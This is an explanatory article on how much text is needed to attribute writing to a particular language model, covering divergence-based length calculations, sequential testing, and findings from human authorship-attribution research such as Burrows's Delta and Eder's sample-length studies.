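# How much text is needed to attribute writing to a specific language model

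## What it means to attribute a text to a language model

Model attribution is the task of identifying which language model produced a text. It grew out of authorship attribution, the study of who wrote an anonymous or disputed text, and takes most of its terms from that field. The questioned text is the one whose source is in doubt. A reference sample is writing known to come from a candidate source, which the investigator collects or generates for comparison. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists academic misconduct, cyberattacks and the training of one model on another's outputs among the reasons for attributing text to a model. How much text is needed depends on exactly what the investigator wants to claim and what other information they have.

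### Language models as distributions over texts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. In an illustrative example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new set of probabilities. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

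Carrying the multiplication on to the last token gives a probability for the entire text. *Context Collapse* (2026) states this as the chain rule, where the bar means "given":

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every model of this kind therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over whole texts, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states formally. The distribution is like a very long list of possible texts with a probability beside each.

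Two models assign different probabilities to the words on that list. Suppose a second model puts 0.40 on "all" and 0.37 on "the". Both models will sometimes write each word. A single "all" is 1.1 times as probable under the first model as under the second (a likelihood ratio of 1.1), which is almost no evidence. But a thousand-word article contains more than a thousand such choices, and small differences can add up to strong evidence. Attribution deals in degrees of probability because a text hardly ever rules a model out altogether.

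The prompt, meaning the instructions and other text given to the model, complicates attribution. Ko and colleagues treat a text as a sample from a model under a particular "generation condition", which covers the prompt, the kind of writing and any other context the model was given. A patent and a product review written by Claude come from different distributions, and the investigator usually has neither prompt. A difference between the questioned text and a reference sample may therefore come from the task rather than the model. The size of this effect depends on the method. When Ko and colleagues changed the kind of writing and the instructions, the accuracy of their own method, ATLAS, fell from 99.7% to 98.0% on texts of roughly 90 to 220 words, while that of an older method, Sniffer, fell from 76.0% to 64.5%.

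### Lab, family and version

An attribution can name the lab that made a model (such as Anthropic), the family of related models it belongs to (Claude Opus) or the particular version (Claude Opus 5.5). *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution at all three levels. In the study, 34 models from 11 labs wrote 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds, and five recent models then tried to name the source of each text without a list to choose from. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, got the lab right for 59.9% of the texts, the family for 41.0% and the version for 10.7%.

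Attributing a text to Claude Opus 5.5 is a more specific claim than attributing it to Claude, which would also be correct if Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written it. The more specific claim therefore needs evidence that distinguishes Opus 5.5 from other Claude models. In the test, Fable 5.2 attributed 97.3% of the Opus 5.5 texts to Anthropic, but it named the correct version for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, including Opus 5.5. If a competition permits one Claude model and bans another, even a confident attribution to Claude can't show whether the permitted model was used.

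Some of that failure is due to the method. Fable 5.2 had no reference samples and relied on what it had learned about other models in training. It named the correct version for 64% of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, which had been public for longer. ATLAS does learn from reference samples, but it is also less accurate on unfamiliar versions. When Ko and colleagues replaced each model with another version from the same family, accuracy at naming the family dropped from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the kind of writing also changed.

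Studies also define "family" differently. Ko and colleagues put everything from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one family and treat Claude as another, so for OpenAI and Anthropic, identifying the family is nearly the same as identifying the lab. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) counts Gemini and Gemma as separate families, although Google makes both. It helps to check which models each study groups together before comparing their "family" accuracies.

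Two version names can refer to the same underlying model, and one name can cover more than one build. The technology site tbreak reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so there may be nothing to tell their texts apart on a harmless subject. Desai and colleagues tested two builds of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one from September and one labelled 1017, as separate entries.

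### Closed-set attribution, open-set attribution and verification

Suppose a newspaper receives a thousand-word op-ed under a human byline, and the editor becomes convinced that a model wrote it. The op-ed is the questioned text, and the editor can ask three different questions about it.

Closed-set attribution means choosing the source of a text from a list known to contain it. For example, if everyone accepts that the contributor used one of three chatbots available at work, the editor can generate op-eds with each and check which chatbot's writing the questioned text most resembles. If the contributor could have used anything, the editor can use the same samples for open-set attribution, in which "none of these" must be a possible answer. Verification is a yes-or-no decision about one named source, as when a colleague of the contributor says that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the piece. These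 definitions come from work on human authors, and *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses nearly the same ones. Some papers, including the survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), use the terms "closed-class" and "open-class" instead.

The same evidence can justify an answer to one question but not to another. Suppose the op-ed reads much more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini. If everyone agrees that it came from one of those three, "Claude" is a reasonable conclusion. Without that agreement, the conclusion is much less secure, because other labs' models can write like Claude. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest detectors assigned at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly assigned 99.3% of Anthropic's texts to Anthropic, but only 51%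 of the texts it assigned to Anthropic were Anthropic's. The colleague's allegation has the same problem, because similarity to Opus 5.5 is weak evidence until the editor knows how many other sources produce equally similar text.

Modarres and colleagues observe that most earlier research studies closed-set attribution. Many of the high published accuracies therefore assume a complete list of candidate models, which an investigator outside the laboratory seldom has.

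### Whether a machine wrote it

Attribution is a separate problem from detection, which means determining only whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Detection is now much easier. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97% of fully machine-written documents while wrongly flagging one of 9,687 human ones. A detector needs no list of candidate models and can use any trait that models share, but shared traits don't help distinguish one model from another.

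Tools built to detect AI text are poor at identifying which model wrote it. When Ko and colleagues tested two well-known detectors on choosing among five model families, Fast-DetectGPT scored 44.4% and Binoculars 45.6%, compared with 99.7% for ATLAS. A high score from a commercial AI detector gives almost no information about which model was involved.

Attributing a text to a model is a claim about its wording. Desai and colleagues judge a document's prose separately from its ideas, and they count any human text that a model has edited as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. In a thousand-word text that is about 20 words, and attributing the text to Claude would be a claim about only those words. An investigator who suspects mixed authorship should therefore say which passages the claim covers.

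### What the investigator holds

Attribution is hardest when the investigator has only a single text. Results can still be good when there are few candidate models and plenty of reference samples. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which a trained classifier picked the right one of five chat systems for 97.1% of texts. Many texts from one account are better than one, provided the same model wrote them all. The investigator has to check this, because people switch models.

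An investigator with access to the suspected system can ask it questions that models are known to answer differently. The same paper describes LLMmap, a tool that identifies 42 model versions from eight crafted exchanges with over 95% accuracy. That is a much larger set than five chat systems, and many of the versions are closely related. However, querying a service reveals which model it is running now, and the questioned text may date from before an update. If the suspect is an agent, the harness (the software that supplies its instructions and tools) also affects its responses.

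Knowing the prompt also helps. Modarres and colleagues collected answers from eight models to the same prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content. A simple classifier using these lists identified the right model 66.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.8% when they first removed the prompt's contribution by subtracting the average of all eight models' answers to the same prompt. An investigator who has the prompt and can run every candidate model on it can do the same.

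If a provider's log records each output with the name of the model that produced it, finding a matching text in the log settles the attribution and is stronger evidence than any statistical analysis of style. However, providers do not open their logs to everyone who asks and may not keep them for long. No provider has a record if someone runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computer. Some providers also watermark their text with a statistical pattern that can be detected with a key, which can allow attribution without a log.

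### Chance level

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. With K equally common candidates, the chance level is 1/K, so 50% for two candidates and 2% for fifty. A method that is right 80% of the time is modestly better than chance with two candidates and far better with fifty. Its answer raises the odds on the named source from 1:1 to 4:1 with two candidates, a fourfold change, and from 1:49 to 4:1 with fifty, a 196-fold change.

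A convenient measure for comparing results is the fraction by which a method reduces the error rate of random guessing. It equals (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the accuracy of random guessing.

| Candidates | Chance level | Accuracy | Guessing errors removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 80% | 60% | Invented example |
| Fifty | 2% | 80% | 80% | Invented example |
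| Eight families | 12.5% | 81.4% | 79% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 72.1% | 44% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 61.4% | 23% | Modarres and colleagues |

Accuracy is almost as high for distinguishing two Llama models as for sorting text into eight model families, but the first result is much weaker relative to chance, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and only one time in eight with eight. For a person accused on the basis of the result, however, the risk of error is the same in both cases, since at 80% accuracy one answer in five is wrong.

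When some sources are more common than others, the baseline to beat is the score from always naming the most common one. Five of the 34 models that Desai and colleagues tested came from Alibaba, so answering "Alibaba" every time would have identified the correct lab 14.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest of their five detectors, did so only 11.1% of the time.

### Tokens, words and bytes

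Studies report length in different units. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at about 75 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words. An unaccented letter, a space or a basic punctuation mark normally takes one byte, so a token is also about four bytes. A thousand English words are therefore roughly 1,300 tokens, or a little over 5,000 bytes.

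Actual texts deviate from the rule. Desai and colleagues report median lengths that work out to about 78 words per 100 tokens for stories and 84 for op-eds. Rare words take more tokens. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. Other languages can also take more tokens per word, and Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German sentence that takes 27 tokens.

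The amount of text in a token also varies between models. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 splits the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. A minimum length given in tokens is therefore incomplete unless it names the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Billing figures can't replace a count of the text itself, because OpenAI's output count includes the reasoning tokens that a model generates before its answer and that the reader never sees.

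## Calculating how much text is needed

An investigator who knows the probability that each candidate model assigns to the questioned text can calculate how much text an attribution needs. Few investigators have all of these probabilities, but the calculation shows what the required length depends on and gives a minimum for methods that use less information.

### Adding up the evidence

Take two candidates, p and q. The likelihood ratio of a text is its probability under p divided by its probability under q. Each of those probabilities is a product over tokens, so the ratio is a product too, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

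ln [p(x) / q(x)] = ln [p(x₁) / q(x₁)] + ln [p(x₂ | x₁) / q(x₂ | x₁)] + … + ln [p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) / q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

This sum is the log-likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A token raises the total if p gave it the higher probability and lowers it otherwise. In the earlier example, the first model gave "all" and "the" probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33, and the second gave them 0.40 and 0.37. An "all" therefore adds ln(0.44/0.40) = 0.095 nats in favour of the first model, and a "the" subtracts 0.114.

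The investigator chooses how large a total is enough. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. If the two candidates were equally likely to begin with, a text that reaches this total leaves about one chance in a thousand that q wrote it.

How quickly the total grows depends on the KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio over texts that p writes. It can be expressed per token, per byte or per text. If the two models in the example agree on every other word, the average gain from one such choice is 0.44 × 0.095 − 0.33 × 0.114, or about 0.0042 nats. Reaching 6.9 nats would take about 1,650 choices like it. In general:

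average length needed = ln(required ratio) / KL divergence

Real text is less uniform than this. Some positions leave almost no choice of next word, such as the second half of a well-known name, while at others two models may differ a lot. The KL divergence averages over all positions.

### How fast the errors shrink

The KL divergence also determines how quickly mistakes become rare. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, apply a standard result from the theory of hypothesis testing. Fix the share of p's own texts that a test may miss, say 5%. For long texts, the false positive rate of the best possible test (the share of q's texts that it assigns to p) then shrinks roughly as

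exp(−n × KL)

where n is the number of tokens and KL is the divergence per token. Statisticians call the rate of shrinkage the error exponent, and here it is simply the KL divergence. Every further 2.3 nats of expected evidence cuts the false positive rate by a factor of ten. Varshney and colleagues wanted to tell human text from machine text, but the mathematics is the same for two models.

This version of the result treats tokens as independent, which they are not. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) lets each token depend on all the tokens before it and proves that both kinds of error still fall exponentially with length. It also proves that for some pairs of models no test can make the errors fall faster than exponentially, because the two error rates add up to at least ½ exp(−n × KL).

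For two models that differ by one nat per token, their formula guarantees an error rate of at most 1% from 440 tokens and 0.1% from 660, but their lower limit does not rule out 1% errors in both directions with as few as four tokens. The guarantee is very cautious because it has to cover every pair of models with that separation, however much the evidence varies from token to token. Halving the separation quadruples the length needed for the guarantee but only doubles the average length.

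### Reading until the evidence suffices

An investigator need not fix the length in advance, since some texts can be attributed early. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test, in which the investigator adds up the log-likelihood ratio token by token, attributes the text to p if the total crosses an upper threshold or to q if it crosses a lower one, and otherwise continues reading. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Wald with showing that the test is optimal for two fully specified hypotheses, meaning that no test with the same error rates needs fewer tokens on average.

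Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use Wald's test to calculate an expected number of tokens. If the investigator accepts an error rate α in each direction, the thresholds lie at plus and minus ln[(1 − α)/α]. When p is the source, the total ends at the upper threshold with probability 1 − α and at the lower one with probability α. Dividing the average final total by the average gain per token gives the expected length:

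expected tokens = {(1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/α] + α ln[α/(1 − α)]} / ΔL

Gundlach and colleagues study which of two models predicts human text better, which is a slightly different question from attribution. Their ΔL is the difference between the two models' losses on human text, where loss is the average negative log-probability per token. If p wrote the text, that difference is exactly the KL divergence, and the formula works for attribution.

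| Error rate in each direction | Threshold | Average evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 2.65 nats |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 4.50 nats |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 6.89 nats |

By this measure, going from one error in 20 to one in 1,000 takes only 2.6 times as much text. Attribution takes a lot of text mainly when the models are similar, because the required length is inversely proportional to the divergence between them.

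### A worked example

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) supplies divergences for real models. The study ran 1,018 open models over the same 10,000 passages and recorded the log-likelihood that each model gave to each passage. The passages averaged 972 bytes, or about 160 words at six bytes per word, and the study reports its divergences in nats per passage. (The token rule of thumb given earlier implies about 5.3 bytes per word, which would raise the word counts below by an eighth.)

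One of the models is Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. A developer fine-tuned a version of it with ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The divergence between the two is 6.99 nats per passage, so reaching 6.9 nats takes almost exactly one passage, or about 160 words on average. Nvidia's ChatQA, another fine-tune of Llama-3-8B, diverges from it by 128.8 nats per passage, so about 9 words would be enough.

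The nearest neighbour is a copy of Llama-3-8B that another user uploaded under a different name. No amount of text can separate the two, because they have the same weights and so define the same distribution. The formula gives about 370,000 words for their measured divergence of 0.003, but the true divergence is zero and the 0.003 is presumably rounding error.

The 160 words are needed to separate two unusually similar models, the ORPO model and its parent. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated typical divergences with the same method and the same passages, in bits per byte (one nat is 1.44 bits). The ORPO model is 0.010 from its parent, while the median fine-tune is 0.40 away. Saved copies of a single model, taken 1,000 training steps apart near the end of its training, differ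 by a median of 0.011.

### Why the average is too short

A 160-word text gives 6.9 nats only on average, so about half of such texts fall short of the threshold, and some point to the wrong model. To find a length that works for most texts, the investigator also needs to know how much the total varies from text to text.

For similar models, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is about twice its mean. This is because q's probabilities add up to one, so the average of q(x)/p(x) over p's texts is also one. If the log-likelihood ratio is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, that average equals exp(−m + v/2), which is one only when v = 2m. The choice between "all" and "the" fits this rule, with a mean of 0.0042 nats and a variance of 0.0083.

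In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie above the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. For 95% of texts to reach 6.9 nats, the mean must satisfy

m − 1.645 √(2m) = 6.9

which gives m = 16.3 nats, well over twice the threshold. Against the ORPO model that takes about 380 words instead of 160. The extra length also reduces outright errors. At 160 words, about 3% of texts would favour the wrong model, compared with about 0.2% at 380. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation when hundreds of tokens contribute to the total, but a rough one for a couple of dozen words.

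### The cost of more candidates

Suppose there are 50 candidates, all equally likely at the start. The odds on the true source begin at 1 to 49, so reaching 1,000 to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 49,000 to 1, or 10.8 nats. That is ln 49 = 3.9 nats more than with two candidates. If every other candidate were as close as the ORPO model, the extra 3.9 nats would require about 90 more words on average.

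The evidence needed to identify a model grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds only 0.7 nats. The number of tokens required for Radvand and colleagues' guarantees grows in the same way. At one nat per token and a 1% error rate, their formula gives 440 tokens with one rival model and 811 with 49.

| Llama-3-8B compared with | Nats per passage | Average length for 1,000 to 1 | Length that is enough for 95% of texts | Same, with 50 candidates |
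|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO fine-tune | 6.99 | 160 words | 380 words | 500 words |
| Tess-2.0 | 28.8 | 40 words | 90 words | 120 words |
| ChatQA | 128.8 | 9 words | 20 words | 27 words |
| Hermes-2-Theta | 222.4 | 5 words | 12 words | 16 words |

The last column treats all 49 rivals as equally close, but real candidates never are. A sentence or two would rule out the distant ones, and the nearest rival then determines how much text is needed. Adding one very similar model to the list can increase that amount more than adding dozens of unrelated models. The starting odds also differ when some sources are more common than others.

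### How far to trust the divergences

The KL divergence is an average over text that a model writes, but *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* had models score existing passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Almost all the models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The study estimated each divergence as half the variance of the log-likelihood ratio across passages, using the relation above in reverse. This works when both models predict the passages well but is less accurate otherwise. As a check, the researchers calculated exact token-by-token divergences between Llama 2 and its chat version. Across passages, the exact values had a correlation of 0.89 with the approximation. This suggests that the method ranks divergences well, but it doesn't show that their sizes are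 right.

The larger values look too large. Kishino and colleagues put the information content of the passages at about 0.71 bits per byte, yet the median divergence between two randomly chosen models is 2.2 bits per byte, three times as much. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits gives a median of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning does, although it usually changes a model's answers very little. If the median for fine-tunes were right, four words would identify the right model at odds of 1,000 to 1. One likely cause is that the variance reflects broad differences in skill. If one model is better at code and another at news, their log-likelihood ratio varies widely from passage to passage. The ORPO figure is more believable, because the approximation works best for models that are close together.

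Passages from the Pile also differ from a chatbot's answers to its users. The difference between two chat models' answers might be larger or smaller than the difference in how they score a web page. Kishino and colleagues got nearly the same results from a fresh sample of the Pile, but they didn't try other kinds of text. The word counts in the table therefore illustrate the method, and an investigator should not use them as minimum lengths.

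### What a real investigator lacks

The calculation also assumes that the investigator knows the probabilities. Anyone can compute them for open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Radvand and colleagues report that OpenAI, Cohere and Google offer token probabilities for closed models through some of their interfaces, while Anthropic's Claude interface does not. A service that reports probabilities for the tokens it generates may not report them for a text that the investigator supplies.

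An investigator who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by sampling the next token many times at every position. In tests of telling human from machine text, Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per position gave estimates close to the exact probabilities for stories and most news, but often not for encyclopedia-style text. At that rate, a 300-token text requires 300,000 samples per candidate model. Detectors often avoid this sampling by scoring the text with a different model, on the grounds that language models resemble each other more than they resemble people. This helps little with attribution, which depends on the differences between models.

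The prompt also matters, because every probability in the sum depends on it. An investigator who omits it or guesses it wrongly compares distributions that neither candidate used. Sampling settings matter for the same reason. The most familiar is temperature, and setting it below 1 makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the first model's probability for "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58. That shift is more than three times the gap between the two models in the example, so a wrong guess about temperature can obscure the difference the investigator is trying to measure.

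Even with access to the models' probabilities, actual tests do worse than the ideal. Radvand and colleagues gave four open models the first 30 tokens of news and Wikipedia passages, had them write 300-token continuations, and assigned each continuation to the model that gave it the highest probability. By the calculation above, 300 tokens is more than enough to distinguish any two models that aren't nearly identical. The test missed at most 4% of the texts by Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, but 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts. Radvand and colleagues attribute Llama 3's higher miss rates to its similarity to Llama 2, a model from the same family. That can't be the whole explanation, because the false positive rates imply that about half of the missed news texts were assigned to Falcon, an unrelated model.

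For any given divergence, the calculated length is a lower bound that only an ideal observer could reach. Gundlach and colleagues account for less capable observers with a "slowdown" factor, which divides the evidence gained from each token. A method that captures a tenth of the available evidence needs ten times as much text, or about 1,600 words on average for the ORPO model. The theory doesn't include a value of this factor for particular methods, so investigators have to measure it on texts whose source they know.

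## What studies of human authors found about length, features and verification

The best-known minimum text lengths for practical attribution methods come from studies of novelists, students and bloggers, done long before anyone had to attribute writing to a language model. Two of the oldest are 10,000 and 5,000 words. Luyckx and Daelemans (2011), in *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, trace the first to John Burrows and the second to Sanderson and Guenter (2006), in *Short Text Authorship Attribution via Sequence Kernels, Markov Chains and Author Unmasking*. Both figures refer to the reference sample for each candidate. A later figure, also 5,000 words and easily confused with these, refers to the questioned text.

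### Burrows's Delta

The later figure comes from experiments with Delta, a method that Burrows published in 2002 and that literary scholars now use routinely. Delta compares how often texts use very common words:

1. List the most common words in the whole collection of texts, typically the top 100 to 1,000.
2. In each text, divide the count of each word by the length of the text to get its relative frequency.
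3. Standardise the frequencies. For each word, subtract the average frequency across the collection and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. Without this step, "the" would count for far more than rarer words.
4. Take the difference between the questioned text and a candidate's writing on each word, ignore the sign, and average over all n words: Delta = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(questioned) − zᵢ(candidate)|, where z is a standardised frequency.
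5. Choose the candidate with the smallest Delta.

Suppose "the" makes up 6% of an average text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and "upon" makes up 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. A questioned text with 6.5% "the" and 0.02% "upon" scores +1 and −1. If the first candidate scores +0.5 and 0, the differences are 0.5 and 1, and their mean, Delta, is 0.75. If the second scores −1 and −0.5, the differences are 2 and 0.5, and Delta is 1.25. The method picks the first candidate because the Delta is lower.

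Short texts make these scores unreliable. An author who uses "the" 6% of the time will write it about 60 times in 1,000 words, but chance will typically move the count by seven or eight. That is about 0.75 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points by which texts in the example usually differ. The chance variation falls to 0.34 points in 5,000 words and 0.17 in 20,000. Delta also ignores word order and every word outside its list, so it uses only part of the evidence that an ideal observer would.

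Another weakness is that Delta always ranks some candidate first, even when the true author is not in the reference set. When the Computational Stylistics Group left out Oscar Wilde, Delta ranked Thomas Hardy first as the author of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*.

### The 5,000-word rule

In *Does Size Matter?*, Eder (2010) used Delta to look for the shortest sample that gives stable results. He published the full study in 2015. His collections included novels in English, Polish, German, Hungarian and French, epic poetry in English and Ancient Greek, and Latin poetry and non-fiction. He drew 500 words at random from each text, ran Delta on the samples and counted the correct attributions. He repeated this with 600 words, 700 words and so on up to 20,000.

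On 63 English novels, attribution accuracy rose steeply as samples got longer, then levelled off. Eder judged samples under 5,000 words poor and those under 3,000 "simply disastrous". According to the Computational Stylistics Group, more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Most other collections needed 5,000 to 10,000 words, but English and Latin poetry needed only about 3,500 and Latin prose about 2,500. Different settings and distance measures changed the accuracy but not the length at which it levelled off. The 5,000-word figure is therefore the length beyond which more text helped little, and it doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

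These samples consisted of single words drawn from throughout a book, whereas the text to be attributed is normally a continuous passage. When Eder repeated the experiment with passages, accuracy was lower in every collection and varied more. The drop was largest for English novels and smallest for Hungarian ones. Differences in how much dialogue and narration a passage contains may explain part of the effect, but not all of it, because it was just as strong in poetry and Latin non-fiction.

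Eder also tested whether scattered fragments can be combined into a usable sample. He built 8,192-word samples from fragments of equal length, doubling that length from two words up to 4,096. Long fragments did slightly worse than short ones, but every size gave acceptable results. This suggests that several short texts by one author can be joined into a usable sample. However, Eder cut his fragments from longer works, and he warned that short poems such as sonnets and epigrams have a compressed style. Emails and social media posts may differ from slices of a novel in the same way.

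### Why there is no single minimum

Eder later revised the rule in *Short samples in authorship attribution* (2017). This time he examined books one at a time, using 100 English novels by 33 authors and a similar Polish collection. For each sample length, he drew 100 random samples from one novel and compared them with the full text of all the others. For many books, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. For John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy never quite levelled off. The method misattributed a few novels, such as Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, at every sample length. The Computational Stylistics Group summarises the range of lengths needed as 1,500 words for some texts and more than 20,000 for others.

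The results may have improved partly because the 2017 experiment kept the reference texts whole, while the earlier experiments seem to have shortened them along with the questioned texts. The samples were again random words, and a continuous passage of 2,000 words would probably give worse results.

An investigator with an anonymous text can't know in advance whether it resembles *The Ambassadors* or *Catriona*. Eder suggests drawing many samples from the text and checking whether they are all assigned to the same author. His measure is the Simpson index, λ = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of samples assigned to author i. If all 100 samples go to one author, λ is 1. If they split evenly among four, it is 0.25. The samples from *Catriona* were scattered among several wrong authors, so an investigator would have had reason to distrust the result. A high index is weaker evidence that a result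 is right, since a method can consistently pick the same wrong author.

### More candidates and more reference text

Luyckx and Daelemans worked with much shorter texts. Their largest collection contained essays of about 1,400 words on the same documentary, written by 145 Dutch-speaking students. They cut each essay into ten fragments, used nine as the reference sample and tried to attribute the tenth, which was about 140 words long. Their features were three-character sequences, such as "the" or "he " (including the space).

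| Candidates | Chance level | Accuracy | Guessing errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 51.0% | 39% |
| 20 | 5% | 32.4% | 29% |
| 145 | 0.7% | 10.6% | 10% |

With 145 students as candidates, the method identified the right author about 10% of the time, roughly 15 times the rate expected by chance. Accuracy fell to about 2% when the method had one reference fragment per student instead of nine. Replacing the default method with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, raised accuracy on the same 145 students from about 10% to 23.8%.

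More reference text doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Luyckx and Daelemans got 51% accuracy with 13 American students who had each written about 3,000 words, but only 44% with eight Dutch-speaking students who had each written about 9,000. They suspect that the number and type of topics explain part of the difference.

Once there are many candidates, adding more can lower accuracy only a little. Zechner, in *A Novel Approach to Authorship Attribution*, compared users of an Irish web forum by their 20 most common words and punctuation marks. With 10,000 words on each side of the comparison, accuracy was about 60% for 100 users and about 50% for 1,000. This fits the earlier calculation that the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

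Much shorter texts can be usable under good conditions. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, trained classifiers on one whole book by each of nine novelists, playwrights and essayists, then tested them on 500-word passages from another book by each. The best classifier was right 86.3% of the time, whereas Delta had been wrong on most of the English novels at 1,000 words. The 5,000-word rule therefore applies to one kind of method under particular conditions, and isn't a reason to dismiss a 500-word text.

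### Accuracy by length in 2026

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) made the most extensive current comparison in *AuthBench*. They assembled 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages, and tested 47 neural models and three simpler methods without training any of the neural models on the benchmark.

In the retrieval test, a method searches about 21,800 documents for others by the same author and succeeds if one appears in its top five results. In the verification test, it predicts whether two documents have the same author. Verification is scored by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the method accepts different-author pairs at the same rate as it rejects same-author pairs. The table gives the best result at each length, with word counts estimated from the rule of thumb for English.

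| Length | Approximate words | Author found in top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | Up to 8 | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 tokens | 8–75 | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 tokens | 75–375 | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 tokens | Over 375 | 54.3% | 4.8% |

The biggest gain in retrieval comes at around 100 tokens. The best method makes few verification errors but finds the author of a long text only about half the time. Much of this difference comes from the size of the search. At a 4.8% error rate, comparing one text with 21,800 others would produce about 1,000 false matches, and the right author has to rank above nearly all of them.

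The verification figures are probably also too high. Huang and colleagues scored all the pairs in the pool, and the mix of languages implies that nearly nine in ten of the different-author pairs were in different languages. Rejecting a match between a Korean text and a Spanish one takes no knowledge of style. This may be why ten tokens seem to be enough for 90% accuracy.

Genre had an even larger effect than length. The best retrieval score was 83.8% for research papers and 8.8% for media reviews. Huang and colleagues caution that length, genre and language overlap in their data, so some of the apparent benefit of longer texts may come from the kinds of writing that tend to be long. Their results don't show the limit of current AI, since Desai and colleagues found that frontier models can name some human authors from a single text.

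### Do function words depend on the topic?

Two texts can resemble each other because they share an author or only because they share a topic. To tell the difference, investigators have traditionally compared function words (such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry little meaning of their own) or syntax (how a writer builds sentences). Every topic requires both, and writers rarely choose them consciously. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used function words to settle who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, and many later studies relied on the same idea.

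Zechner tested whether the use of function words depends only on the author, using novels by H. Rider Haggard. The task was to match samples from the same book, out of 20 books, using only the 20 most common words. Because Haggard wrote all the books, a feature that depended only on the author would have scored about 5%, the chance level. With enough text, the function words scored over 50%. Counts of grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects, did about as well, so syntax also varies with the book.

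In a second test, Zechner matched one group of each author's novels with another group by the same author, and syntax was far more accurate than function words. Syntax therefore seems to depend less on topic, although a book is only a rough substitute for a topic, since novels also differ in their narrators, characters and amount of dialogue. Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007) found in *Measuring Differentiability* that even pronouns can reflect the plot. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's novels, "he" is more common in *The Scarlet Letter* and "she" in *The House of the Seven Gables*.

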